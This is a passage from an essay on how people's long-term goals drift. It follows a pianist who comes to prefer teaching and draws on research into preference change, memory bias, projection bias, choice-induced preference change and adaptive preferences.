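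Generalised conditioning starts from a change in some of a person's beliefs or desires and works out what the rest of her preferences should then be. It does not explain the initial change, such as why a teacher came to care more about her pupils. Bradley (2007), in *The kinematics of belief and desire*, describes preference change as a matter of judgement and making up one's mind, which fits someone who changes through reflection more closely than someone who drifts. Grüne-Yanoff, in *Preference change and conservatism*, objects that the model ignores information about how similar different sets of preferences are. A model that used this information could require people to make the smallest change that fits the new preference.

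Strohmaier and Messerli's model is meant to show why one person changes when another doesn't. They imagine two medical students, Doyle and Paris, who prefer medicine to physics equally strongly. Both see a patient die, which pushes them towards physics with an intensity of 7. Doyle switches to physics because his commitment to preferring medicine is 6, while Paris, whose commitment is 8, still prefers medicine. When an experience is intense enough to change someone, they give up whichever preferences have the smallest total commitment. Doyle therefore moves physics above medicine without also moving biology above it.

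Commitment here means how hard a desire is to change, which is different from how strong it is. A fickle lover wants one person desperately and then changes his mind two days later. Most people only slightly prefer having $1,010 to $1,000, but it would take something like conversion to a religion of poverty to change that preference.

The model suits sudden change better than drift. If each piano lesson has an intensity of 1 and the pianist's commitment to performing is 6, no lesson will change her, even after ten years of lessons. Lessons could still change her by weakening her commitment, but Strohmaier and Messerli leave open what makes commitments grow or shrink. They also admit that it would be hard to measure an experience's intensity separately from its effect on preferences. Without such a measure, our only evidence that Doyle's experience was intense enough would be that he changed.

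### Asking the earlier self

One way to sort these cases is to imagine giving the earlier self all of the later self's information. If the earlier self would then want what the later self wants, the person learned something; otherwise, their goal changed. Learning in this sense is close to Bradley's classical conditioning, in which new information comes in and fundamental desires stay the same.

The information has to work as a reason, though. The outgoing person lost their taste for company after a letter told them of a death. Sending the letter a year earlier would probably have had the same effect, but this doesn't show that they were learning how to get what they wanted. We need to ask what their old preferences would recommend given the news, leaving aside the effect of the shock.

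Pat, the waitress in Millgram's paper, counts as having learned something, because she changed her plan but kept her goal of dancing. She waited tables in New York to support herself as a dancer. She began each job with enthusiasm, but soon hated it, fought with her boss and got fired. Eventually she noticed that she was crying all the time, and she gave up waitressing. She now works for an architect and dances in the evenings. If she had known at the start how waitressing would go, she would surely have looked for another day job straight away.

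The goal of Dietrich and List's businessman, by contrast, does seem to have changed. Before the crash, he already knew that planes crash, that he would die one day and that charities need money. If he had also been given a full account of the accident and his later life at that point, he would quite possibly have found it strange and gone back to making money, in which case his goal changed.

The same question can separate the two explanations of the pianist's 28. Suppose we tell her at twenty-five that an hour of teaching will eventually count for 28 instead of 3. If the increase comes from skill, her present preferences already favour the teaching life, which will give her a utility of 20 a week compared with 12.2 as a performer. If it comes from a change in taste, she can judge seven hours of teaching only by her present tastes. By that measure they are worth 10.6, so she would rather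 stay a performer. We couldn't tell the two explanations apart from her timetable, but we might from her answer, if she could predict it accurately.

### Information that comes only with the change

The businessman's case is less clear if he learned from the crash what it is like to expect to die within a minute. He could not have learned that from a written account. Since the crash also changed what he cared about, it would then be what the philosopher L. A. Paul calls a transformative experience.

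We could give the earlier businessman this knowledge only by putting him through the crash. He would then want to give his money away, and we would conclude that he had learned something. We would conclude the same about anyone who acquired a new goal through experience, so the test would be useless. If we leave the knowledge out, he still wants to make money, and we conclude that his goal changed. A defender of fixed tastes could fairly object that we withheld the most important fact from the businessman.

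We would like to consult someone who knows what the crash was like but hasn't been changed by it. There may be no fact about what such a person would want. The same problem arises more gradually for the pianist. At thirty-five she knows how it feels to hear a pupil play well after nine years of lessons, and she could hardly have learned this without becoming attached to the pupil over those years.

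People can get some of the information with less commitment. The young pianist could talk to older teachers, or follow Millgram's advice to try out the parts of a big goal that seem most likely to disappoint. But the teachers' reports may leave out what matters most, and a long enough trial would start to change her too.

It would also help to know what she wanted after she stopped teaching. Suppose that after five years away she still remembered her pupils and how much the lessons had meant to her, but again wanted above all to perform. That would suggest that teaching had been sustaining her desire to teach, since the information alone did not. Stigler and Becker could reply that her consumption capital had run down, because skills fade without use.

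## How present satisfaction changes the value given to past and future

Reinterpretation happens when a person's present state changes the value or meaning they give to past or expected experiences. How satisfied people are with their present life can affect how they judge their past and future. If the pianist gave up teaching for five years, she could judge it without the pleasure of last Tuesday's lesson fresh in her mind, but people rarely get that distance.

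It could alter the pianist's ranking of long-run plans in four steps:

1. She finds that she enjoys teaching.
2. She sees her past differently. Perhaps she remembers her first lessons as less tedious than they were, or comes to think of her years of practice as a teacher's training.
3. She expects to keep enjoying teaching, and the concerts she might still give seem less attractive.
4. When she compares a life of teaching with a life of performing, teaching comes out ahead.

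This chain is reconstructed from the work of philosophers, psychologists and economists who each studied one or two of its links. The economist Richard Easterlin came close to stating all of it in 2001. Prati and Senik (2020) summarise his view in *Feeling Good or Feeling Better?* They write that people get used to a higher income, raise their aspirations, and then judge both their past and their future by the new standard. People typically think they were worse off before and will be better off later, and they base their choices on false expectations. But Easterlin was explaining how people judge their income, which a person could misjudge for a lifetime without acquiring a new goal.

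### A ranking that reverses

To illustrate the last step, suppose the pianist scores performing and teaching out of ten for how good each was in the past, how good it is now and how good she expects it to be. She then moves each past and expected score halfway towards that activity's present score.

| | Past | Present | Expected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performing, at first | 6 | 5 | 8 | 19 |
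| Teaching, at first | 2 | 9 | 4 | 15 |
| Performing, after reinterpretation | 5.5 | 5 | 6.5 | 17 |
| Teaching, after reinterpretation | 5.5 | 9 | 6.5 | 21 |

Performing led by 19 to 15, but teaching now leads by 21 to 17. Her present scores have not changed. In effect, she has counted them twice and her original past and expected scores at half their value. The two activities now have equal past scores and equal expected scores, so teaching's four-point lead comes entirely from how much more she is enjoying it at the moment.

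Halfway is an arbitrary choice. If she moved the scores only a quarter of the way, the two plans would tie at 18, and if she moved them less than that, performing would still score higher.

Counting the past scores at all seems odd. The pianist can't change how much she enjoyed her concerts at twenty-five, and economists usually advise people to ignore what they can no longer affect. Past enjoyment is evidence about future enjoyment, but she has presumably already used it to set her expected scores, so adding the past scores would count that evidence twice.

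Leaving out the past changes how strong the effect has to be:

| Scores that count | At first (performing to teaching) | After moving halfway | Move needed for teaching to lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past, present and expected | 19 to 15 | 17 to 21 | More than a quarter of the way |
| Present and expected | 13 to 13 | 11.5 to 15.5 | Any move at all |
| Expected only | 8 to 4 | 6.5 to 6.5 | More than halfway |

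The last row probably fits a careful chooser best, since she is choosing a future. Only a large distortion would change her mind. Memory could still influence her, because if she remembers her early lessons more fondly, she might expect more from later ones. Prati and Senik quote Daniel Kahneman and his co-authors as saying that people can learn only from the satisfaction they remember, so a distorted memory will govern what they go on to prefer.

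### How later events change what earlier ones were worth

The philosopher David Velleman gives a different reason for counting the past. In *Well-Being and Time*, he argues that the value of a life isn't the sum of how well it goes from moment to moment. Suppose one life starts in deprivation and ends in success, and another starts in success and ends in misery. Most people would think the improving life is better, even if the good and bad moments in the two lives match exactly.

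Velleman disagrees with the philosopher Michael Slote's suggestion that good things count for more simply because they come late. A politician who could have ten successful years either in their thirties or in their fifties might have no preference if they knew only the timing. They would care if they learned that the later success would result from a long struggle, while the earlier one would come just before a collapse. If years of struggle ended in a lottery win instead of an election victory, the politician might be just as well off from then on, but the struggle would have been unnecessary.

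Later events can change what earlier ones contributed to a life, though not how they felt at the time. Velleman compares two people who each have ten bad years of marriage followed by happiness. One divorces and is happy with somebody else. The other stays, and the marriage becomes happy. The bad years were equally bad, but the second person can see them as the foundation of the later happiness, while the first may see them as a loss.

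Velleman answers the objection that the second life is better only because that person's wish for the first marriage to work came true. He supposes that both people also wished just as strongly to start again with someone new, but never acted on it. Each life then fulfils one wish and frustrates the other, and he still prefers the life in which the efforts paid off.

On this view, the value of the pianist's years of practice depends on what she does later, so it isn't fixed at a score of 6. The years may turn out to have been essential to her success if she becomes a fine teacher, or largely wasted if she leaves music to sell insurance. She could therefore be right to give her past a new value even if she remembers every day of it accurately. This differs from a memory error because correcting her memory wouldn't change her mind.

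But the argument doesn't favour teaching in particular. She practised to perform, and Velleman thinks it may matter more to fulfil a desire after struggling for it than to fulfil one without having invested anything in it. A concert career at forty might redeem her years of practice better than teaching would. If she sees teaching as the natural end of the story, this may be because she is content with it and no longer looking for another ending.

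### How memory moves with the present

People can also misremember their earlier views. In a 1973 experiment by George Goethals and Richard Reckman, which Wolfe and Williams summarise, high-school students stated their views on bussing pupils between districts to achieve racial integration. Each student then joined a small discussion with others who agreed with them, except for one member who was working for the experimenters and argued hard for the other side. The students' views moved towards this person's. When they tried to recall their original views, their recollections were closer to their new views than to the ones they had first stated.

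The psychologist Michael Ross proposed in 1989 that people recall an old attitude by starting from their present one and judging whether they are likely to have changed. On this account, the students assumed that their views on bussing were stable, so they concluded that they had always thought much as they did now. People who expect change make the opposite mistake and exaggerate how different they used to be, according to a review of this work in *Cultural Asymmetry Between Perceptions of Past and Future Personal Change*.

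Remembered feelings seem to change in the same way. According to *Depression history and memory bias for specific daily emotions*, people often infer how they felt about an event from what they think of it now, and the more their view has changed, the less accurately they remember the feeling. If so, a pianist who decides that her practice years were a worthwhile apprenticeship may also come to remember them as happier than they were.

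Health researchers face this problem when they ask whether a treatment has improved a patient's life. Suppose a patient rates her quality of life at 4 out of 10 before treatment and 6 afterwards. When she is asked after treatment to rate the earlier period again, she gives it 2, which raises her measured improvement from two points to four. Researchers call this a response shift. She may be using the numbers differently, have changed her mind about what matters most, or now mean something else by "quality of life". Only a change in what matters to her would be a change in her goals, and her ratings alone can't show which of the three has happened.

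Some evidence suggests that patients' ratings reflect more than a change in how they use the scale. *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility* (Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin, 2003) cites a study in which people without kidney disease guessed that life on dialysis would rate 0.39, on a scale where 0 is as bad as death and 1 is perfect health. Dialysis patients rated their own lives 0.56. In a later study, a more precise scale widened such gaps, though it should have narrowed them if patients were merely rating more generously.

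Stroom (2025), in *Productivity and stress recollection inaccuracy*, used the same kind of re-rating with 772 Dutch people who worked from home during the pandemic. In June 2020 they rated five aspects of their work, including productivity and stress. About five months later they rated the present and re-rated June. The new ratings for June were lower than the originals on all five aspects, and were more often closer to people's current ratings than to their original ones. People's accounts of how things had changed from one period to another stayed fairly consistent, even though they recalled the levels wrongly.

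Studies of life satisfaction complicate the pattern described so far, and assumed in the worked example, in which memory moves towards the present. In *Feeling Good Is Feeling Better* (2022), Prati and Senik analysed surveys of more than 60,000 adults in four countries and found that happy people tend to exaggerate how much their lives have improved, while unhappy people tend to exaggerate how much theirs have got worse.

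The British survey asked 20,269 people in successive years to rate their satisfaction from 1 to 7, and to say whether they were more satisfied than a year earlier, less satisfied or about the same. Their answers matched the change in their ratings only 46 per cent of the time. In another 16.5 per cent of cases, people reported an improvement when their rating hadn't risen, and in 8 per cent they reported a decline when it hadn't fallen. In the rest, they said "about the same" when their rating had changed.

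The clearest results come from people who gave the same rating two years running. Prati and Senik estimated that an employed married woman of average age and income who had rated her life 6 both times had a 34 per cent chance of saying she had become more satisfied and a 4.5 per cent chance of saying she had become less satisfied. If she had rated it 3 both times, the two probabilities were almost exactly reversed.

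The other surveys point in a similar direction:

- In Germany, 11,056 people who had rated their lives every year for a decade picked the one of nine line graphs that best showed how their satisfaction had gone. The happiest tended to pick steady improvement.
- In France, average satisfaction in June 2017 was 6.6 out of 10. A year later, a different sample recalled it as 6.4.
- In the United States, about 4,000 people recalled being less happy five years earlier than Americans had said they were at the time.

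Prati and Senik considered whether rounding on the rating scale could explain the result. Someone whose satisfaction rises from 5.1 to 5.4 will answer 5 both times, yet truthfully report an improvement. But small declines should be just as common as small rises, and it is hard to see why rounding would lead happy people to report improvements and unhappy people to report declines.

Another possibility is that people remember an earlier year as more typical than it was. Someone whose happiness score was 6 in both years would then recall a lower score and report an improvement, while someone who scored 3 in both years would recall a higher one and report a decline. This could happen even if present happiness had no effect on memory.

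The best evidence on longer periods comes from *Is there an 'end of history illusion' for life satisfaction?* (Harris and Busseri, 2019), which used three surveys of the same 2,390 American adults, each about nine years apart. In the second survey, people recalled their lives ten years earlier as 7.45 out of 10 on average, but they had given 7.91 in the first survey, so they again remembered the past as worse than they had rated it. Their recalled ratings correlated slightly more strongly with their current ratings (0.42) than with their original ones (0.39). Together with the 0.46 correlation between current and original ratings, this implies that among people who had originally given the same rating, those who were happier nine years later tended to recall a better past.

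This fits the halfway move better than it fits Prati and Senik's account, and suggests that both patterns may be real. People may underrate the past in general while also letting their present feelings influence how they rate it. Ross's theory could explain this, since many people believe that life gets better with time. However, a theory that allows errors in both directions will fit any result unless researchers independently measure what people believe about change.

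For the pianist, the result depends on whether contentment lowers her memory of both activities or only of performing. Suppose it lowers her memory of the whole period by two points, so that performing's past score falls to 4 and teaching's to 0. If her expected scores still move halfway, the two plans tie at 15.5. Teaching gains no advantage because both activities are affected equally. But if she thinks of those years as her time as a performer, only performing's score may fall, and teaching then wins by 17.5 to 15.5.

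### How present tastes colour forecasts

Loewenstein and colleagues argue that people usually know in which direction their tastes will change but underestimate how far. Their term for this is projection bias. If u(c, s) is the utility of an experience c to someone whose tastes are in state s, the formula is

predicted utility = (1 − α) × u(c, future state) + α × u(c, present state).

The number α lies between 0 and 1 and measures the strength of the bias. Suppose teaching is worth 9 to the pianist now but will be worth only 4 in ten years, when she will be tired of it. With an α of 0, she correctly predicts 4. With an α of 1, she predicts 9, as if her tastes would never change. With an α of 0.5, she predicts 6.5, the expected score teaching had after the halfway move.

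Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen tested this on office workers in 1998. They offered each worker a snack to be delivered a week later, either late in the afternoon, when the worker would probably be hungry, or just after lunch. They also varied whether the workers were hungry when they chose. The table gives the percentage who chose something unhealthy, such as a Mars bar, over fruit.

| | Will be hungry | Will be full |
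|---|---|---|
| Hungry when choosing | 78 | 42 |
| Full when choosing | 56 | 26 |

The workers allowed for the change, but not enough. Of those who would be full when the snack came, 26 per cent chose an unhealthy one if they were already full when choosing, compared with 42 per cent if they were hungry. Treating the percentages as utilities, which is only a rough guide, gives an α of about 0.3 for the hungry workers and about 0.4 for the full workers. These people had been getting hungry every afternoon for years, so lack of experience can't explain the error.

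The same pattern appears over longer periods. In one study, patients waiting for a kidney transplant predicted what their quality of life would be a year later with a transplant and without one. Those who got a kidney had a lower quality of life than they had predicted, and those who didn't had a higher one. Loewenstein and colleagues think people underestimate how much they will adapt. They cite another study in which asking people to think about adaptation brought their predictions closer to what patients report.

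Projection bias doesn't by itself start a change of goal, because its effect depends on what a person likes at the time. At twenty-five, it would have made the pianist too sure that she would always want to perform. Once she likes teaching, the same bias can lead her to plan on thirty more years of it after one good year.

In a model by Loewenstein and colleagues, a person gets used to a higher standard of living and comes to value income more than she had foreseen. She saves less than she intended, and may work more or retire later. Her long-run plan changes gradually without her intending it. The researchers derived this result from the model, though, and didn't observe anyone's retirement.

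A wrong forecast of future satisfaction is not necessarily goal drift. A pianist who wants a satisfying life in music, and who wrongly thinks that teaching will always satisfy her, has acquired only a derived preference for teaching, as a means to the life she already wanted. A new understanding of what her past was for seems more likely to change her goal than a wrong forecast does.

### Whether people expect to change

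Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013), in *The End of History Illusion*, found that people of all ages thought they had changed a lot in the past ten years but would change little in the next ten. They studied more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68, mostly recruited through the website of a French television programme about happiness. In each study, some people described how they had been ten years earlier and others predicted how they would be ten years later. The researchers compared each age group's predictions with the reports of people ten years older, so that, for example, thirty-year-olds and forty-year-olds were describing the same decade of life.

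In the study of values, the one closest to long-term goals, 2,717 people rated the importance of ten basic values, such as success and security. People predicted less change in their values than people ten years older reported. The gap was smaller among older people but remained in those over fifty. The researchers found similar gaps for personality and for preferences such as favourite music, hobbies and holidays.

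To show that the error could be expensive, they asked 170 people about concerts. Those who imagined seeing their current favourite band in ten years would pay $129 on average, while those who imagined seeing their favourite band of ten years ago in the coming week would pay $80. Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, objects that the comparison isn't fair because people know what became of their old favourites, and may have heard several bad albums from them since or already seen them live many times.

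Jarrett's main complaint is that nobody followed the same people over time, so the older group may have misremembered. Quoidbach and colleagues had tried to address this with a separate survey that measured the personalities of 3,808 Americans twice, about ten years apart. On a measure of agreement where 1 means no change, the Americans' two sets of answers scored 0.52. In the French sample, current personality scored 0.51 against recalled personality and 0.65 against predicted personality. So people recalled about the right amount of change but predicted too little. The comparison is awkward because the two surveys used different questionnaires. There was also no such check for values.

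The recall experiments suggest that the gap the researchers found may be too small or too large. It is too small if people remember their old attitudes as too close to their present ones, because the older group will then have understated how much they changed. It is too large if people exaggerate their own progress.

The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg has raised a statistical objection, which the writer David Berreby reports. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that each of five preferences will change. The best answer for each one is "the same", so they predict no changes. But they should expect 1.5 changes on average, and there is an 83 per cent chance of at least one. Someone looking back counts the changes that happened. People looking ahead and people looking back would then give different answers even if everyone had a perfectly accurate view of the future.

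Quoidbach and colleagues had partly anticipated this objection. They asked another 1,163 people how much they had changed "as a person" overall and how much they would change, and people again predicted less change than others reported. According to their supplementary material, people in the study of preferences originally answered on a four-point scale from "certainly the same" to "certainly different", which the researchers reduced to "same" or "different". On the full scale, which let people express some doubt, the effect was about a third as large but still statistically significant. So Ellenberg's objection may account for much of the effect in that study, but probably not all of it.

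The two sides drew opposite conclusions from the long American survey, although it should have settled the matter, at least for life satisfaction. Harris and Busseri found that people's average life satisfaction was 7.98 at the start and 7.94 ten years later, though they had expected it to rise to 8.20. Younger people were too optimistic and older people too pessimistic.

Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2020), in *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think*, reply that averages hide individual changes. If one person's satisfaction rises by two points and another's falls by two, the average stays the same even though both have changed. They reanalysed data from 3,909 participants, ignoring the direction of change, and found that satisfaction changed more than participants had predicted.

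Individuals did change more than the averages suggest, but the difference was only about 0.15 of a point on an eleven-point scale, and some of it may be noise. A person whose satisfaction hasn't changed may answer 7 in one survey and 8 in the next because of the weather, and this counts as a change. Someone who rates the present and the future in one sitting, however, will be in the same mood for both.

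In Harris and Busseri's data, people's satisfaction ratings in the second survey correlated at 0.52 with their ratings nine years later, while their forecasts correlated with those later ratings at only 0.36. People might therefore forecast their overall satisfaction better by relying more on their present satisfaction. The same may well not be true of tastes and values, since a person can be equally satisfied with two lives that have quite different aims.

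### Why the pianist may notice nothing

To discover that her goals have changed, the pianist has to compare what she wants now with what she used to want. If she relies on memory, reinterpretation may already have altered it. She used to score teaching at 2 and now scores it at 9. If her memory of the old score has moved halfway toward the new one, she remembers 5.5, and the change seems to be 3.5 points instead of 7. If her memory had moved all the way, she would think she had always loved teaching.

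People also misremember what they used to expect from their future. *Self-serving biases shape the relationship between future thinking and remembering of elections* compared what American voters predicted before the Harris–Trump election with what they later recalled predicting. Harris voters remembered being more hopeful than they had been, and Trump voters remembered being less hopeful. The researchers suggest, as a possibility to test, that people adjust the remembered forecast to make sense of how they feel now. A contented teacher might similarly misremember having had little hope of a concert career.

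In most of these results, people's memories were biased but still contained real information about the past, so Greenwald's (1980) comparison of the self to a totalitarian state that rewrites its own history is too strong for them. If the pianist exaggerates how much her life has improved, as many happy people seem to, she will notice a change, but she may describe it as things having gone well rather than as a change in what she wants.

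Evidence from outside her memory would help. A diary from when she was twenty-five might record how much she dreaded Saturday lessons, or an old friend might remember her saying she would give it all up for one good season of concerts. But the diary wouldn't settle which set of wants she should prefer. After reading it, she might reasonably think that at twenty-five she hadn't yet understood what teaching could be.

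### From a changed forecast to a changed goal

Hardly any of this research measured whether people's long-term plans changed. Goethals and Reckman studied recalled opinions, Prati and Senik studied recalled satisfaction, and the study of office workers looked at their choice of snack. In *Was I Happy Then?*, an article by the Association for Psychological Science, Prati and Senik say they still plan to investigate how biased memories affect behaviour, such as willingness to take risks or start a business.

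One experiment does connect a false belief about the past with a lasting change in attitude. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) secretly altered some of people's answers to a political questionnaire and found that their opinions had shifted when they rated the same issues a week later. This makes it more believable that a changed memory can change an attitude, but the follow-up came after only a week, a short time compared with a career.

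A ranking that rests on present satisfaction may not last. Suppose the pianist has a miserable term in which her best pupils leave, and her present score for teaching drops from 9 to 3. If she starts again from her original past and expected scores and moves each halfway toward 3, teaching's past score becomes 2.5 and its expected score 3.5. Its total falls to 9, far below performing's 17. On these numbers she would rank teaching first in good terms and performing first in bad ones, which is too unstable to count as drift. For the change to last, either her satisfaction has to continue or the reinterpretation has to survive without it, perhaps because she now has a settled account of her life in which everything led up to teaching.

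A good test would follow young musicians for ten years or more, asking them every year which life they wanted, how satisfied they were, what they remembered and what they expected. If reinterpretation causes their goals to change, changes in satisfaction should come first, then changes in memory and expectation, and only then a new ranking of plans. The study would also have to separate this from the effect of choosing itself, since taking a teaching job might change what a musician wants regardless of how satisfying the job is. The most informative cases would be musicians who came to prefer teaching and then had several bad years of it. If they still wanted to teach, present satisfaction could no longer explain their preference.

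## How wants adjust to past choices and available options

A musician who takes a teaching job may come to value teaching because they chose it, even if performing would have satisfied them just as well. They may also come to value it because no orchestra would hire them. Psychologists have studied the effect of choosing mostly with minor decisions, such as which poster to take home. Philosophers have been more interested in the effect of having few options, partly because it makes people's stated wants a poor guide to what they have lost.

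### Coming to prefer what one chose

*Postdecision Changes in the Desirability of Alternatives* (Brehm, 1956) reports the best-known experiment on choosing. Female students rated eight products, including a toaster, a desk lamp and a portable radio, on a scale from 1 to 8. As payment, most of them could then choose between two of the products. Brehm boxed up the chosen one and put it with the student's belongings, and the student later rated all eight again.

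When the two products had similar ratings at first and the student read nothing more about them, the chosen one rose by about 0.3 points and the rejected one fell by about 0.7. These figures allow for the tendency of extreme ratings to move back towards the middle. Students who received a product as a gift rated it no higher afterwards. Brehm was testing Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, which holds that people feel uncomfortable when their thoughts don't fit together. On this account, a student who has chosen the radio dislikes thinking about the toaster's good points, so she comes to think less of it.

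Psychologists had used this design for over fifty years when Chen and Risen proved, in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010), that it would produce the same kind of result even if nobody's preferences changed. They assumed only that people's ratings and choices both reflect what they like, and that the ratings do so imperfectly.

Suppose 100 musicians each rate performing and teaching at 6 out of 10, but these ratings are slightly inaccurate. Accurate ratings would be 7 for performing and 5 for teaching for half the musicians, and the reverse for the other half. Each musician then chooses the career they like more and rates both again, this time accurately. The chosen career now averages 7 and the rejected one 5, a gap of two points, although every musician likes both careers as much as before. Even if a fifth of them had mistakenly chosen the career they like less, the averages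 would still differ, at 6.6 and 5.4.

A comparison group that rates both lives twice without choosing doesn't solve the problem. The researcher has no choices by which to sort that group's answers, so performing and teaching would each average 6 both times. The difference between this group and the first would look like an effect of choosing.

Brehm's comparison had a similar flaw. He left out 48 students who chose the product they had rated lower, but his gift group must have included some students who would have done the same. He reported that leaving out the 48 couldn't explain his results, since their ratings had, if anything, also moved in favour of what they chose. But Chen and Risen's argument predicts that movement, because a student who rates the toaster above the radio and then takes the radio probably liked the radio more than her first rating suggested.

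They found the same mistake in a 2007 study of four-year-olds. The researchers picked three stickers that a child seemed to like equally and let the child choose between two of them, A and B. They then offered the child a choice between the rejected sticker, B, and the third one, C. The children took B only 37 per cent of the time. The researchers had expected 50 per cent if choosing didn't affect what the children liked, so they concluded that rejecting B had made the children like it less.

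But a child is unlikely to like three stickers exactly equally. A child who picks A over B probably ranks them A, B, C; A, C, B; or C, A, B. B comes before C in only one of these orders, so we should expect children to take B over C about a third of the time, which is close to what they did.

### What remains without the artefact

Chen and Risen also tested their argument on people. Half the students ranked fifteen art prints, chose between the prints they had ranked seventh and ninth, and then ranked all fifteen again. The other half ranked the prints twice before making that choice, so it could not affect either ranking. The table shows how many places, on average, the chosen print gained on the rejected one between the two rankings.

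| | Chose before the second ranking | Chose after it |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment (80 students) | 2.20 | 1.75 |
| Second experiment (100 students) | 1.94 | 0.94 |

In the first experiment, students' liking for a print rose almost as much when they were going to choose it later as when they had already chosen it, and chance could easily explain the difference. In the second experiment, students knew they would definitely get the print they chose, which should have given them more reason to justify their choice. The difference between the groups was larger but narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. Even then, about half of the apparent effect of choosing occurred before students had chosen.

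Other researchers have removed the artefact by making sure that the choice reveals nothing about what people like. *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm* (Izuma and Murayama, 2013) describes a study in which people believed they were choosing between two holiday destinations that flashed up too briefly to read. The screen actually showed nonsense. People still gave a higher rating to the destination they thought they had picked, but their ratings didn't change when a computer picked for them.

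Izuma and Murayama combined four studies that dealt with the artefact and found an effect size (Cohen's d) of 0.26, compared with 0.61 in an earlier analysis of studies with the old design. Cohen's d measures a difference in units of standard deviation, and by convention 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them* (Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, 2021) combined 43 artefact-free studies of 2,191 people and found an effect of 0.40, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.32 to 0.49. It found no evidence that journals had inflated the effect by publishing only positive results.

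However, two experiments found no evidence that choosing changes preferences. One, reported in *Do Choices Affect Preferences?*, asked participants specifically to compare the items. The other, a large preregistered test described in *Does Choice Change Preferences?*, had people choose between lotteries for real money, and its design in effect randomised their first choices. Picking a lottery once did not make them more likely to pick it again.

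The lottery result may be consistent with the meta-analysis. People have much more room to reconsider how good a painting or a holiday is than a lottery with stated prizes and odds. If that explains the difference, choosing a career should affect how much people like it in the way choosing a holiday does, because nobody can state the value of a life of teaching as precisely as that of a lottery prize. On balance, choosing something seems to make people like it slightly more, at least when its value is open to interpretation.

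### Choices that people never made

People can also come to prefer an option because they wrongly believe they chose it. In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2013), 40 people looked at pairs of photographs and chose the more attractive face in each. For some pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the face they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed no more than a third of these swaps. In the rest, they explained why they preferred a face they had rejected a few seconds earlier.

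Later in the session, they saw all the pairs again and picked the same face as before in 93 per cent of the untouched pairs but only 57 per cent of the swapped ones. When they hadn't noticed the swap, the figure was 44 per cent, so they chose the face they had first rejected more often than not.

The artefact can't explain this, because the experimenters decided which pairs to swap, and the 57 per cent includes the swaps that people noticed. Looking at a face for longer doesn't seem to be enough to produce the effect either. In a second experiment, people who held the rejected face for ten seconds, knowing they had rejected it, stuck to their original choice 78 per cent of the time, compared with 62 per cent for people who had been tricked.

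Johansson and colleagues favour an explanation called self-perception, in which people work out what they like partly from what they believe they have done. They doubt that discomfort drives the change. Pupils widen when people are surprised or thinking hard, and in another of their studies, participants' pupils didn't widen when they failed to notice a swap.

If they are right, a pianist might come to value teaching by looking back at her own record. She sees that she has taken on pupils for ten years and concludes that she must care about teaching. This could happen even if she took them only because every audition had failed, provided that she now remembers it as a choice. That is plausible because memories tend to shift to fit what people now think, though no one has tested the idea on careers.

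### How long the change lasts

In most of these experiments, people gave their final answers within the hour. A change of long-term goal has to survive for years.

In the political experiments by Strandberg and colleagues mentioned earlier, participants marked their views on twelve issues, such as who should run Swedish schools, on a scale from 0 to 100. Software then moved two of the answers to the opposite side of the scale before an experimenter went over them. Participants corrected about half of the altered answers and accepted the rest as their own. A week later, 41 per cent of the accepted answers in the first experiment and 47 per cent in the second were still on the side opposite the participant's original answer. Over the same week, 12 and 17 per cent of the unaltered answers also switched sides.

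These percentages overstate the effect. People mostly accepted changes to opinions they had felt less sure of, and such opinions might have shifted more anyway. A fairer comparison is between all the altered answers, including the corrected ones, and the untouched ones. By that measure, the false answers moved opinions by about 13 points at first and 5 points a week later in the first experiment, and by about 12 and then 7 points in the second.

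Strandberg and colleagues also tested whether people's opinions moved further when they had to give reasons for a false answer than when they only had to confirm it. This is relevant to long-term goals because people spend years explaining to others why their jobs are worth doing. Across all the altered answers, giving reasons made no statistically significant difference. Among the false answers people accepted, those who had to give reasons moved about ten points further. But they also corrected more of the false answers, so the ones they accepted may have been their weakest opinions.

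There is little evidence on longer periods. Izuma and Murayama cite a study of faces in which false feedback changed preferences at first but had no effect a week later. Tali Sharot and colleagues reported in 2012 that hypothetical choices between holidays still affected people's ratings about three years later. Izuma and Murayama are not convinced, because the choices meant to measure the artefact took place three years after the main ones, and people may have made them more or less carefully. Sharot and colleagues also reported no significant difference between the two conditions after three years.

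### Arguing for a view one doesn't hold

In the induced-compliance experiment, people write an essay against their own opinion, and only some of them feel free to refuse. Dissonance theory also predicts that those who feel free will change their opinion more, because they can't tell themselves that somebody made them write the essay. This is relevant to careers, since jobs often require people to speak up for things they don't believe in.

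Vaidis and Sleegers led a test of this prediction with 4,898 participants in 39 laboratories (*A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, 2024). People who argued against their own view ended up with much the same opinions whether or not they felt free to refuse. But they ended up closer to the opposing view than people who had written about something neutral.

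This is a serious problem for the idea that people change their minds to justify a free choice, but it leaves open the simpler idea that people can persuade themselves by arguing for something. A pianist who spends every September telling parents how much children gain from lessons may come to believe it more strongly, whether or not she felt free to take the job. The stronger belief wouldn't by itself be a new goal, but it could give her a reason to care more about teaching.

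### Sour grapes

So far the pianist has had a choice, or at least thought she did. Suppose instead that she auditions for six years without success, then finds that she no longer wants to perform and that concerts now seem to her like showing off.

Jon Elster compared this kind of change to the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. He called a preference adaptive if it had shifted to fit the available options without its holder noticing. (Von Weizsäcker used "adaptive preference" more broadly, for any taste that moves towards what a person currently has.) If the pianist's change of heart lasts, her long-term goal has changed without her deciding to change it.

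*Sour grapes*, a chapter of Elster's 1983 book of the same name, describes a problem for utilitarians, who judge a policy by how well it satisfies people's wants. The fox in the fable stops wanting the grapes because he can't have them, so by this standard, keeping him away from them seems harmless. Similarly, if a town closed its only concert hall and its musicians gradually lost interest in performing, a survey of their wants ten years later would show no harm.

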